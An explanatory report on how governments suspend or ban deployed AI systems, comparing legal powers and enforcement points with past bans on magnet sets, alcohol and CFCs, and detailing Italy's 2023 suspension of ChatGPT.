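# Suspending and Banning Deployed AI Systems

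## What it means to suspend or ban an AI system

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT for users in the country.

Several governments have since issued orders of this kind, against chatbots, image generators, driverless taxis and, in June 2026, one of the most capable AI models then on the market. All of these were deployed systems, meaning AI systems that people outside the developer can already use. Proposals to halt AI development target models that are still being built and raise different problems, although governments sometimes seek both kinds of restriction at once. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to keep minors off ChatGPT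 and to stop OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails approved by a third party, according to *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026).

### Suspension, prohibition, withdrawal and recall

A suspension stops a product for a time, or until the company meets stated conditions, called exit conditions. In the Italian case, the Garante gave OpenAI until the end of April 2023 to correct its privacy notices, its handling of people's data rights and its legal basis for using their data (*ChatGPT*, press release, April 2023). A prohibition, or ban, forbids a product, or some use of it, with no date or condition for its return.

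People commonly call both suspensions and prohibitions "bans", and the difference between them can be small in practice. A suspension lasts as long as a prohibition would if the company cannot or will not meet the conditions for lifting it, and legislatures sometimes repeal prohibitions.

Two further terms come from product safety law, where withdrawal means taking goods off the shelf and recall means getting them back from customers. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies both to software. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines withdrawal as any measure to keep an AI system that is in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as any measure to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A company can do both at once by shutting off a chatbot that runs on its own servers. If the software runs on other people's machines, however, a withdrawal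 stops new copies but leaves existing ones running.

### What an order can forbid

The simplest order bans a product or a whole category of products. For example, a Chinese rule of July 2026 led ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to pull their AI-companion apps (Stanciuc, 2026, *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*).

An order may instead forbid a particular use and leave the product online. Scribner notes that Illinois bars AI from independently providing mental-health treatment but allows some administrative and supplementary uses. Such rules are hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots, since a user can steer the conversation to almost any topic. Nevada addresses this by regulating the company's conduct. It bars AI systems from posing as mental-health providers and bars anyone from designing a system to give professional mental-health care.

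Orders can also target a class of users. In June 2026, the American government told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national's access to two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would disable both models for all its customers. Paganini (2026) explained in *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models* that the company could not reliably tell foreign nationals from other users in real time.

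Finally, an order can forbid the processing of data. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023* temporarily limited data processing but did not ban the product itself. A chatbot can hardly serve people in Italy without processing some of their personal data, so the order affected users as a product ban would have. Data orders can also cover earlier stages of a system's development than product bans do. The Garante objected to how OpenAI had collected its training data as well as to the resulting service.

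In both the Italian and the American case, a fairly narrow order shut off the whole service for people or uses not specified in the order. How much an order affects depends partly on how precisely the company can separate its users and its data.

### Where an order can act

The provider is the obvious recipient of a suspension or ban order because it has the widest range of options. It can shut the model down everywhere, remove one feature, close particular accounts, or refuse service to users who appear to be in a given country (geoblocking). But the provider may be abroad, with no staff or assets that the authority can reach, and it may ignore the order.

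Authorities then turn to the firms in between. Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* sets out an unusually explicit ladder for this. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can ask a court to make firms withdraw their services from a provider that has broken the rules, even if that means ending an existing contract. The Act's examples include:

- payment firms, which can stop subscriptions from British customers but have no hold over free use;
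- search engines, which can make a service harder to find;
- advertising networks, which can cut off another source of income.

If that has failed to prevent significant harm, or probably would fail, another section of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom ask a court for orders against internet access providers and app stores. An internet access provider can block its customers' traffic to a site, though customers who disguise their location may get through. An app store can delist an app to prevent new downloads, but installed copies keep working as long as the provider's servers respond to them. The court must, as far as possible, limit the effects to British users and leave their access to other internet services intact.

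EU product law also treats blocking as a last resort. Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which covers product safety enforcement, an authority may have access to a website restricted only if a serious risk remains, no other effective means exists, and a request to remove content or display a warning has not been followed. An Australian Government draft bill of September 2026 would require fewer steps. It would let the country's online safety commissioner send removal notices to app stores and search engines over apps designed or used mainly to make fake nude images, if the commissioner has reasonable grounds.

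Cloud hosts, the companies that rent out servers, are a less settled case. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Act 2021 review issues paper* (2024) treats hosting as a separate category and gives Amazon Web Services as an example. The British Act names no cloud hosts among its examples, but its definition of an "access facility" seems wide enough to include them, since it covers any infrastructure through which users reach a service if the owner can alter it to impede them. In principle a host could stop a model more thoroughly than any internet block, because it controls the machines the model runs on. But shutting down those machines may also cut off users in every other country, and the provider can move to another host or run its own data centres.

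A ban can also apply to users. Scribner reports that New York City's public schools have banned certain generative AI for students. A school can enforce such a rule on its devices and in its classrooms, but it has little control over a student's phone at home. A rule for users can keep a product out of an institution, but the product stays available to everyone else.

### Hosted and open-weight models

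All of this assumes that somebody can turn the model off, which depends on where it runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the provider can do: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model.

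The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The controls available to a host don't work on downloaded copies. Whoever has a copy can remove the safety mechanisms, train the model further for another purpose, build it into an autonomous agent and distribute the result, all without the developer's help or knowledge. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that most developers of these models withhold the training data and methods, even though the models are often called open source.

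A developer can release the weights of a closed model at any time but cannot take them back afterward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there is no way to roll back all existing copies. Open models are also harder to repair. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for everyone at once, while the developer of an open one has no guarantee that users will install the update. This matters for suspensions because the condition for ending one is usually that the developer make repairs. Some users also deliberately disable safeguards, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) refers to thousands of open-weight text models that people have trained further specifically for that purpose.

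Orders against open-weight models can still have some effect. The largest models need more computing power than most people own, so many users reach them through a company's servers, and an authority can order that company to stop. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, publishes weights and also runs its own chatbot. An order can remove the chatbot from a country's app stores while the weights stay in circulation. This will mostly affect casual users. It won't stop people who have the hardware and a strong reason to want the model, and they are the people an order most needs to reach if the concern is deliberate misuse.

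Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, have so far mostly been hosted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites the research institute Epoch AI's estimate of six months to a year. If that gap holds, suspending a hosted frontier model keeps its level of ability from becoming widely available for some months, but probably not for years.

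### What a lawful order needs

Requirements differ between countries, but European and British law agree on most of the essentials, and EU law spells them out most fully.

An authority needs a statutory power to suspend or ban an AI system. The Garante relied on the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which lets data protection authorities impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The choice of power shapes the order, so a data protection authority whose real concern is children's safety still has to frame its order around data.

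It also needs a finding of fact. The AI Act's procedure, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, runs in steps:

1. An authority with sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk evaluates it against the Act.
2. If the system falls short, the authority requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a period of at most 15 working days.
3. If the company does not act adequately, the authority takes provisional measures of its own, up to a prohibition on the national market.
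4. If neither the Commission nor another member state's authority objects within three months, the measure counts as justified.

The 2019 product regulation requires that a finding of "serious risk" be based on an assessment of the hazard's nature and likelihood. The existence of safer products is not a ground for finding that a product poses a serious risk. The regulation does not address the opposite argument, that a company's product should be spared because its rivals' products are just as dangerous.

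Normally the company must have a chance to reply before the order takes effect. The same regulation gives it at least 10 working days, unless urgency makes that impossible. In that case, the authority must hear the company as soon as it can afterwards and promptly review what it did. Article 94 of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, extends these rights to providers of general-purpose models. An authority can easily claim urgency, and within days of the ChatGPT order the Italian lawyer Carlo Blengino (2023) complained that the Garante had done so without giving reasons. British law guards against this by requiring Ofcom to explain to the court why it has given no notice.

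Proportionality means the order should do no more damage than its purpose warrants. Under the data protection regulation's preamble, in activeMind.legal's *Recital 129*, authorities should avoid "superfluous costs and excessive inconveniences" for those affected. A British court must weigh the rights of the provider, the intermediary that will carry out the order, and British users. With a popular chatbot, the users may well be the most important consideration, since most of them have done nothing wrong and some have built their work around it.

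The last requirement is a route of appeal. EU authorities must state the exact grounds for an order and tell the company what remedies it has and the deadline for using them. In Britain, a court is involved from the start, and every order must have an expiry date or a fixed period.

The American order of June 2026 was based on export controls and national security, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an obvious interest, but its criteria are close to what EU law already requires of an authority that wants to take an ordinary product, such as a toaster, off the market.

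### Five questions for each case

Five questions make the cases comparable.

1. Which legal power did the authority use? The answer settles whom the order could bind and what it could forbid.
2. What actually stopped? This may be more than the order required, as in June 2026, or a good deal less.
3. How far did people get round it? Circumvention is continued use of the banned product by the people whom the ban targets. Substitution is a move to another product that does much the same. An authority that objects to one company's handling of data may not mind substitution at all, whereas for an authority that fears a capability it can defeat the whole purpose.
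4. What did the order cost, and who paid? Users lose a tool, the company loses income and trust, and the authority may spend years in court.
5. How did it end? The company may have met the exit conditions, a court may have struck the order down, or the authority may have let it lapse. Some orders are still in force against companies that never complied.

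## Earlier product bans: small magnets, alcohol and CFCs

Bans on ordinary products have run for much longer than any ban on an AI system, so there is better evidence of their effects. Small magnets in the United States are especially useful to study because regulators restricted them, a court struck down the restrictions, and regulators then restricted them again. Alcohol prohibition is known as the great failure among bans, and the phase-out of CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, as the great success. Both reputations are roughly right, though historians still argue about prohibition.

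### Small magnets in the United States

Around 2009, American companies began selling sets of small, powerful magnets as desk toys. A typical set held 100 to 200 balls, each about five millimetres across. The appeals judge Ebel (2016) explained in *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* that if a child swallows two or more of the magnets, they can clamp together through the wall of the gut and kill the tissue between them.

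The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency responsible for such products, had four main ways to act:

- It can set a safety standard, which limits how a product may perform or prescribes warnings. The Commission must show that the standard is reasonably necessary, that its benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome rule would do.
- It can ban a product outright, but only if no feasible standard would protect the public.
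- It can order a particular company to stop selling a product and recall it, after an administrative hearing. For this it must find a "substantial product hazard", meaning that the product breaks a safety standard or has a dangerous defect.
- It can go to a federal court, either to have an imminently hazardous product seized or recalled, or to halt sales while its own case against the company continues.

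An existing standard kept such magnets out of toys for children under 14 by capping their strength at 50 on a scale called the flux index. The magnets in the desk sets measured 400 to 500. But the standard applied only to products designed or marketed for children, so companies could still sell the sets to adults, and children kept finding them.

In May 2012 the Commission required the thirteen leading distributors to report what they knew about the hazard. Ebel recounts that by July ten had agreed to stop importing and distributing the sets. The Commission brought complaints against the other three. The best known was Maxfield and Oberton, the maker of Buckyballs. CPSC (2012) announced on 25 July that the commissioners had voted 3–1 to seek an order to stop the firm from selling its magnets. Maxfield and Oberton protested in *Buckyballs Launches Save Our Balls Video Campaign* (2012) that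 the agency was effectively trying to put it out of business, and said it had 2.5 million responsible adult customers.

The dominant firm had closed by December. Americans bought 2.7 million magnet sets between 2009 and 2012, but sales then fell below 25,000 a year. The Commission achieved nearly all of this through negotiation and the threat of litigation, before it had any general rule against the sets.

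The Commission issued the rule in October 2014, applying the toy standard's limits on size and strength to magnet sets sold as entertainment for people of any age. Legally the rule was a standard, but the usual magnet sets could not meet it, and Zen Magnets, the only importer still selling them, argued that it amounted to a ban. The law firm Mintz's *Tenth Circuit Stays April 1 Effective Date of CPSC's Magnets Safety Rule* (2015) reports that the appeals court temporarily suspended the rule on 1 April 2015, the day it was due to take effect. The Commission nevertheless counts that day as the rule's start.

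### Why the court struck the rule down

In November 2016 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado and neighbouring states, vacated the rule by two votes to one. Ebel, writing for the majority, found three gaps in the Commission's evidence but did not hold that the magnets were safe.

The Commission had estimated that the rule would prevent about 900 injuries a year, using data from January 2009 to June 2012. Those data ended just as its own enforcement campaign took most of the sets off the market. Injuries had since declined, and the Commission had not explained why the decline would end without a new rule. When a regulator acts informally first, early success weakens the case for a formal rule.

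The injury reports were also vague. Of the 86 emergency-room reports behind the estimate, only nine definitely involved magnet sets. The Commission classed the other 77 as "possibly" involving them, based on phrases such as "magnetic marble". The true number of injuries might therefore have been anywhere from 90 to 900 a year.

Finally, the Commission had ignored some users. Physicists and teachers had written that they used the magnets to demonstrate protein structure or geometry. The Commission recorded only "some unknown quantity of lost utility" and did not consider how common these uses were or whether other products could be used instead.

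One of the three judges, Robert Bacharach, disagreed. He thought the record was sufficient to show an unreasonable risk of injury, Christophi reported for Courthouse News.

The Commission did not issue its second rule until 2022. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Magnets* (2022) covers jewellery and other amusement products as well as magnet sets, and exempts magnets sold solely to educators, researchers and other professionals for their work. It applies to products manufactured after 21 October 2022. Trade groups challenged this rule too, and the same court upheld it in March 2025.

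By then the Commission had corrected its calculations. It counted only injuries that it could clearly tie to the products, which came to more than 700 a year and cost society $51.8 million. It estimated that buyers and sellers would lose between $2 million and $35 million. Moritz (2025), in *Magnetsafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, accepted that the data were imperfect but found that the Commission had admitted their limits and that the benefits exceeded the costs in every scenario.

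However, her opinion makes a serious error in stating that nearly 10% of the children in one hospital study died. According to CPSC, the study covered 596 patients at 25 children's hospitals, and 9.6% of them suffered complications such as a perforated gut. When CPSC approved the rule, it knew of seven deaths in total, two of them outside the United States.

### Whether the magnet restrictions reduced injuries

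Most of the evidence comes from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, which collects reports from a sample of hospital emergency departments and weights them to estimate national totals. CPSC used it to compare the years before, during and after its first rule. *Pediatric Magnet Ingestions After Federal Rule Changes, 2009-2019* (Flaherty, Buchmiller and colleagues, 2020) used the same system but dated the restrictions from the earlier enforcement campaign. HealthDay (2020) reported the study's rates. Poison centres keep a separate national database of the cases people call them about.

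| Measure | Before | Sets mostly off the market | After the 2016 ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits a year, estimated by CPSC | 2,300 (2010–13) | 1,300 (2014–16) | 2,400 (2017–21) |
| Emergency visits per 100,000 children, from Flaherty and colleagues | 3.58 (2009–12) | 2.83 (2013–16) | 5.16 (2017–19) |
| Poison-centre cases a year | 418 (2008–11) | 281 (2012–17) | 1,249 (2018–19) |

All three measures fell and then rose. A further analysis of the hospital data shows the same pattern. gutsandgrowth's *Outcome of Zen Magnets v Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), a doctor's blog, reports that this analysis estimated 1,598 suspected ingestions a year with the magnet sets off the market and 2,826 with them on it. However, the hospital analyses all use the same records, so they count as one piece of evidence and the poison-centre cases as another.

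New poison-centre cases rose by 344% after the rule was overturned, from 281 to 1,249. BMJ Group's *Thousands of young children worldwide still swallowing magnets despite increased regs* gives the rise as 444%, a figure that is often repeated but wrong, because the later number is 444% of the earlier one. The 344% rise is still far larger than the rise in emergency visits, and some of it may reflect parents who had heard of the danger and were quicker to call.

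The hospital estimates are also less precise than they look. CPSC based its figure for 2014–16 on a total of 200 actual cases. Its estimate of 1,800 visits in 2019, when the sets were back on sale, is not significantly higher than its estimate of 1,200 in 2015.

The trade groups told the court in 2025 that the pattern was only a correlation. Moritz replied that the Commission had not based its main calculation on the pattern, so the ruling does not settle whether the pattern was causal. There was no comparison group of American children who could still buy the magnets freely. The trade groups also pointed out that children were swallowing more small objects of every kind, and the American Academy of Pediatrics published an abstract linking the stay-at-home period of 2020 with a rise in swallowed objects. But magnet cases began to climb in 2017, before either change. It is also hard to think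 of another cause that would have reduced cases when the sets disappeared and increased them when the sets returned.

The restrictions probably did reduce injuries, but the 2014 rule was only partly responsible. *Trends of Magnet Ingestion in Children, an Ironic Attraction* reports that emergency visits peaked at 3,167 in 2012 and fell steadily to 1,907 in 2015. The margins of error overlap, but the timing fits the collapse in sales, which came two years before the rule.

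Sales fell by more than 95%, while injuries fell by less than half. Some sets were presumably still in people's homes. Children also swallow magnets from other sources, such as kitchen magnets and older toys, and banning one product does not prevent the harm caused by others. CPSC could not identify the product in three-quarters of the emergency cases.

None of these figures goes past 2021, so they can't show whether the 2022 rule has worked. The market is harder to police than it was during the 2012 campaign. Until mid-2012 most sellers were bookshops, gift shops and other physical stores, but nearly all sellers are now online. CPSC's contractor found 69 sellers on online platforms in late 2018. Two years later only nine of those were still selling magnet sets, and CPSC had found 29 new sellers. Sellers outside the United States were mainly in China and Hong Kong.

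Orders against single companies work poorly in such a market because, as Moritz noted, a recall covers one firm's product and an imitation can take its place. Such orders can also be very slow. The Commission began its recall case against Zen in 2012. An administrative judge ruled largely for the company in March 2016, and the Commission later set that ruling aside. CPSC's *Ingestion of High-Powered Magnetic Balls and Magnetic Cubes Poses Serious Risk* (2021) finally announced the recall of 10 million magnets in August 2021.

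### My Friend Cayla

German law made it much easier for a regulator to ban a talking doll called My Friend Cayla. The doll sent a child's questions over Bluetooth to an app on a nearby phone, which used the internet to find answers. The connection had no password, so a stranger within range could listen through the doll or speak to the child. In February 2017 the Bundesnetzagentur, the German telecommunications regulator, declared the doll an illegal listening device. German law forbade anyone to make, sell or own a transmitter that was disguised as an everyday object and suited to secret recording. The regulator only had to show that the doll fitted this description, whereas the American Commission had to count injuries and weigh benefits when it dealt with magnets. Shops withdrew the doll, and the regulator told parents to destroy any they had already bought, but said it did not intend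 to take action against parents who kept them. That was sensible, because searching private homes would have been impractical, but it means nobody knows how many dolls stayed in use.

### Alcohol prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution took effect in January 1920. It banned the manufacture, sale, transport, import and export of intoxicating drinks, but not buying or drinking them. Congress passed the Volstead Act to enforce the amendment and set the limit at 0.5% alcohol. The act allowed wine for religious use and alcohol on a doctor's prescription. It also let households make cider and fruit juice for themselves, and much of that juice became wine.

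Nobody recorded how much Americans drank during Prohibition, because the trade was illegal. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel (1991) estimated it from four things that tend to rise with drinking: deaths from cirrhosis, deaths from alcoholism, admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. They compared each of these with recorded consumption in the years before and after Prohibition, then used the relationships they found to estimate consumption in the 1920s.

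By one estimate, alcohol consumption fell at the start of Prohibition to about 30% of its earlier level, then climbed back to 60–70% over the next several years. Immediately after repeal, consumption was about the same as in the last years of Prohibition, and it took roughly another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

The method assumes that a given amount of drinking led to the same number of deaths and arrests under Prohibition as at other times, which is open to doubt. Bootleg liquor was often toxic, so deaths blamed on alcoholism might overstate how much people drank. If the police grew more tolerant of drunks, arrests would understate it. Cirrhosis usually follows years of heavy drinking, so it is a poor measure of sudden changes in drinking or of moderate drinking.

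Critics also dispute how much of the fall Prohibition caused. Many states had already banned alcohol, the government had restricted brewing and distilling during the First World War, and cirrhosis deaths were dropping before 1920. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2004) tried to separate the effect of the bans from these other influences and concluded that Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by only about 10–20%. *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (2006), by the historian Jack Blocker, is more favorable and argues that Prohibition lowered consumption and kept its political support until the Depression changed voters' priorities.

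These positions are closer than they sound, since nearly everyone accepts that Americans drank less under Prohibition, at least for a while. People disagree about how much of the drop the law caused and whether it justified the law's harms.

The alcohol ban did harm partly by creating an illegal market. Almost anyone with sugar, yeast and a still could make alcohol, and smugglers brought in more from Canada and the Caribbean, where it was legal. Smugglers and bootleggers preferred spirits to beer because a lorry of whisky holds far more alcohol and is worth more for the same risk of arrest, so the ban shifted drinkers towards stronger drinks. The federal government required manufacturers to add poisons to industrial alcohol to deter people from drinking it. Bootleggers stole it and often failed to purify it, and some of their customers went blind or died. Gangs grew rich and fought over territory,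 and the Treasury lost the tax on a large industry.

By the early 1930s that lost revenue and the lost jobs mattered a great deal. Congress allowed weak beer again from April 1933, and the states completed ratification of the Twenty-first Amendment, which repealed Prohibition, on 5 December. Drinking did not jump at once, which suggests that the law was no longer reducing it much. But 1934 was also a year of mass unemployment, and many people who wanted a drink could not afford one.

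### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as the coolant in refrigerators, the propellant in spray cans and the gas that expands insulating foam. Industry liked them because they are very stable and harmless to breathe in small amounts. Their stability also lets them survive long enough to reach the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and the chlorine they release destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

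The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began by limiting CFCs rather than banning them. It required richer countries to freeze production and consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut them to 80% and eventually 50% of those levels. As the scientific findings grew more alarming and substitutes improved, governments tightened the schedule. In 1990 they agreed on a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for richer countries to the start of 1996. Poorer countries had to freeze production and consumption in 1999, cut them by 50% by 2005 and 85% by 2007, and end them by 2010. A few essential uses, such as asthma inhalers, were exempt.

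Chemical companies could accept the CFC ban partly because they could sell replacements. A fairly small number of companies made CFCs. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply and announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. Companies like DuPont were well placed to supply the replacements, which included HCFCs (related gases that do less damage to ozone) and HFCs (which do almost none). Some users instead switched to hydrocarbons or redesigned their products so they didn't need such gases.

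The HFCs that replaced CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to amend the protocol to reduce them as well. They could do this using the schedules, reporting rules and regular meetings the treaty already had.

The treaty required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members and, later, to stop exporting CFCs to them. It also restricted trade in products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that refused to join would therefore lose access to suppliers and customers, and would lose more of them as other countries joined.

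The threat alone would have been unfair to countries that had done little to cause the damage and were just beginning to buy refrigerators. In 1990 the protocol's members created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of converting factories in poorer ones. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. Both joined, and every UN member state has since ratified the protocol.

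The treaty faced its hardest test after CFC production was supposed to have ended. CFC-11 breaks down slowly and at a known rate, so its concentration should fall along a predictable path if nobody is making more. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) reported, from measurements at remote stations around the world, that this fall had slowed by roughly half from about 2012. The paper calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain a sudden increase, and the pattern in the measurements pointed to eastern Asia.

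Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced part of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. They used measurements from stations downwind of China, in South Korea and Japan. When a pulse of CFC-11 arrived, they used weather models to work out where the air had been. They found that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, chiefly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. That accounted for around half of the global increase. The measurements did not cover the rest of China well enough to show whether the remainder came from there.

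In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked better. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal production sites, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level. Scientists had taken about six years to detect the breach and trace it, but the gas lasts for decades in the atmosphere, so even a late discovery prevented most of the damage.

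### Conditions that favour a ban

Five conditions help to explain why these bans turned out so differently.

1. There are few makers. In 2012 the Commission could empty most of the American magnet market by dealing with thirteen distributors, and a handful of companies dominated CFC production, as a handful dominate frontier AI models today. Prohibition had to contend with anyone who owned a still.
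2. Good substitutes exist. Refrigerator makers wanted a cold refrigerator and did not care which gas was inside. The substitute must also lack the original harm, or at least have less of it. Prohibition pushed drinkers from beer to spirits, which was worse.
3. Someone can detect breaches. CFC-11 gave itself away in the air thousands of kilometres from the factories. A bottle in a cellar or a doll in a bedroom gives off no such signal.
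4. Demand is weak or soon fades. Magnet sets were a novelty that few people missed for long, whereas drinking was an old habit and for some people an addiction. Persistent demand keeps prices high enough to reward smugglers.
5. Countries agree across borders. The Montreal Protocol left almost nowhere to buy CFCs legally. American alcohol law stopped at the Canadian border, and an American magnet rule does not bind a seller in Hong Kong who posts small parcels.

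Four bans are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially since the CFC ban met nearly all of them and the alcohol ban almost none. The Chinese foam factories are an exception, because detection worked even though there were many factories, they had a lasting reason to cheat, and the legal substitutes cost more. It worked because the Chinese government was willing to act on what the scientists found.

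Miron and Zwiebel estimate that drinking was lowest at the start of Prohibition and rose again as the illegal trade grew. If illegal suppliers generally need time to organise, a suspension of a few months could work in a market where a permanent ban would gradually fail.

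## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023 and reopened it on 28 April, after meeting most of the Garante's conditions. The legal dispute lasted until 2026 and ended without the court deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The Garante had used the same power against a smaller product eight weeks before the ChatGPT order. On 2 February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company that makes the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Replika did not check its users' ages, although its replies could be sexual, and the Garante held that children could not validly enter the contract Luka relied on to process their data. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million.

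### The data breach and the emergency order

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its later decision to fine OpenAI, the fault lasted nine hours and could also have revealed the names, email addresses and last four card digits of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. It affected 1.2% of the subscribers active at the time, including at most 440 people in Italy. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day.

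Press reports about the breach led the Garante to open an investigation. But when it issued its emergency order ten days later, it did not list the breach among its reasons. The Garante's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023) rests on four objections to how ChatGPT normally worked:

- OpenAI did not tell users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it did with the data.
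- It had no adequate legal basis for using personal data to train its models. EU law recognises six, including consent, the performance of a contract, and "legitimate interest", which covers a company's own purposes if people's rights do not outweigh them.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, which breached the rule that personal data must be accurate.
- Nothing stopped children under 13 from signing up, although OpenAI's own terms excluded them, and they could receive answers unsuitable for their age.

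Fixing the bug therefore could not end the suspension. OpenAI had to change how it ran the service.

The Garante normally decides through its four-member board, but in urgent cases its president can act alone. Such an order lapses unless the board ratifies it at its next meeting, which must take place within 30 days. The president issued the ChatGPT order under Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows regulators to limit or ban data processing. The board ratified the order on 8 April.

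The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. The company had 20 days to report what it had done and 60 days to appeal. Disobeying the order could bring a large fine and, under Italian law, a prison sentence of three months to two years. Italy would have struggled to enforce either penalty against a company with no office in the EU, but it did not have to try. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) reports that OpenAI blocked ChatGPT and formally told the Garante it was willing to cooperate.

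The Garante applied the order to the data of everyone in Italy, partly because OpenAI did not check ages and so could not have excluded only the children. The law firm Freshfields' *Italian ban on AI chatbot lifted* explains that the block worked on IP addresses, which identify an internet connection and roughly where it is. The block cut off a service with 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, but it did nothing for Italians who had never used ChatGPT and whose data OpenAI had used in training. Someone in France, for example, could still ask ChatGPT about a person in Italy and get a false answer.

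### The conditions for ChatGPT's return

OpenAI emailed the Garante on 3 April, and its executives met the Garante's board by video two days later. In two further letters, OpenAI offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the order. The board replied with nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The suspension would end as soon as OpenAI met the first seven.

| Condition | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
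|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice on how it uses personal data for training, addressed to non-users as well | 30 April | Published one |
| 2. Let people in Italy, including non-users, object to the use of their data for training | 30 April | Put a form online for people across Europe |
| 3. Let people correct false information about themselves, or have their data erased if correction is impossible | 30 April | Took requests by form and email, but said it was still researching how to make corrections |
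| 4. Show the notice to new users before they register and to existing users when they return | 30 April | Added links and a "Welcome back, Italy!" page |
| 5. Stop using a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6. Let users refuse to have their conversations used for training | 30 April | Provided an opt-out |
| 7. Ask all users in Italy their age and keep minors out | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users to confirm their age |
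| 8. Submit a plan for verifying ages | 31 May, to start by 30 September | Hired Yoti, an age-checking company |
| 9. Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran a small campaign without agreeing the content |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned the same day. The seventh condition, read literally, would have shut out everyone under 18, but the Garante allowed OpenAI to admit 13- to 17-year-olds who said that a parent had agreed. Anyone could enter a false date of birth.

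Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that many of the changes OpenAI made in response to Italy's order applied across Europe. According to Freshfields, the new notice and the objection form also covered Britain and Switzerland. Yoti's age checks, however, were only for users in Italy.

None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to delete its training data or retrain a model. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) noted that it was still unclear whether OpenAI had lawfully collected the data it had already used, or whether it would delete someone's data on request. The Garante had suspended ChatGPT partly because its training lacked a legal basis. It let the same models return once OpenAI had named legitimate interest as the basis, but reserved the right to judge later whether that was sufficient.

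OpenAI also told the Garante that it could not yet prevent ChatGPT from producing false information. It said that if it could not correct an error about someone, it would try to keep that person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. More than a year later, the Garante still considered the problem far from solved. So the suspension worked best on things OpenAI could change by editing its website, and had little effect on the two objections about the models.

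The last two conditions were due after ChatGPT returned to Italy. OpenAI met the one on age verification by using Yoti, which could estimate a user's age from a selfie, read it from an identity document, or check that the user held a credit card. Yoti passed only the result to OpenAI. OpenAI put the average error of the selfie method at 1.79 years, which is too large to tell a 12-year-old reliably from a 13-year-old.

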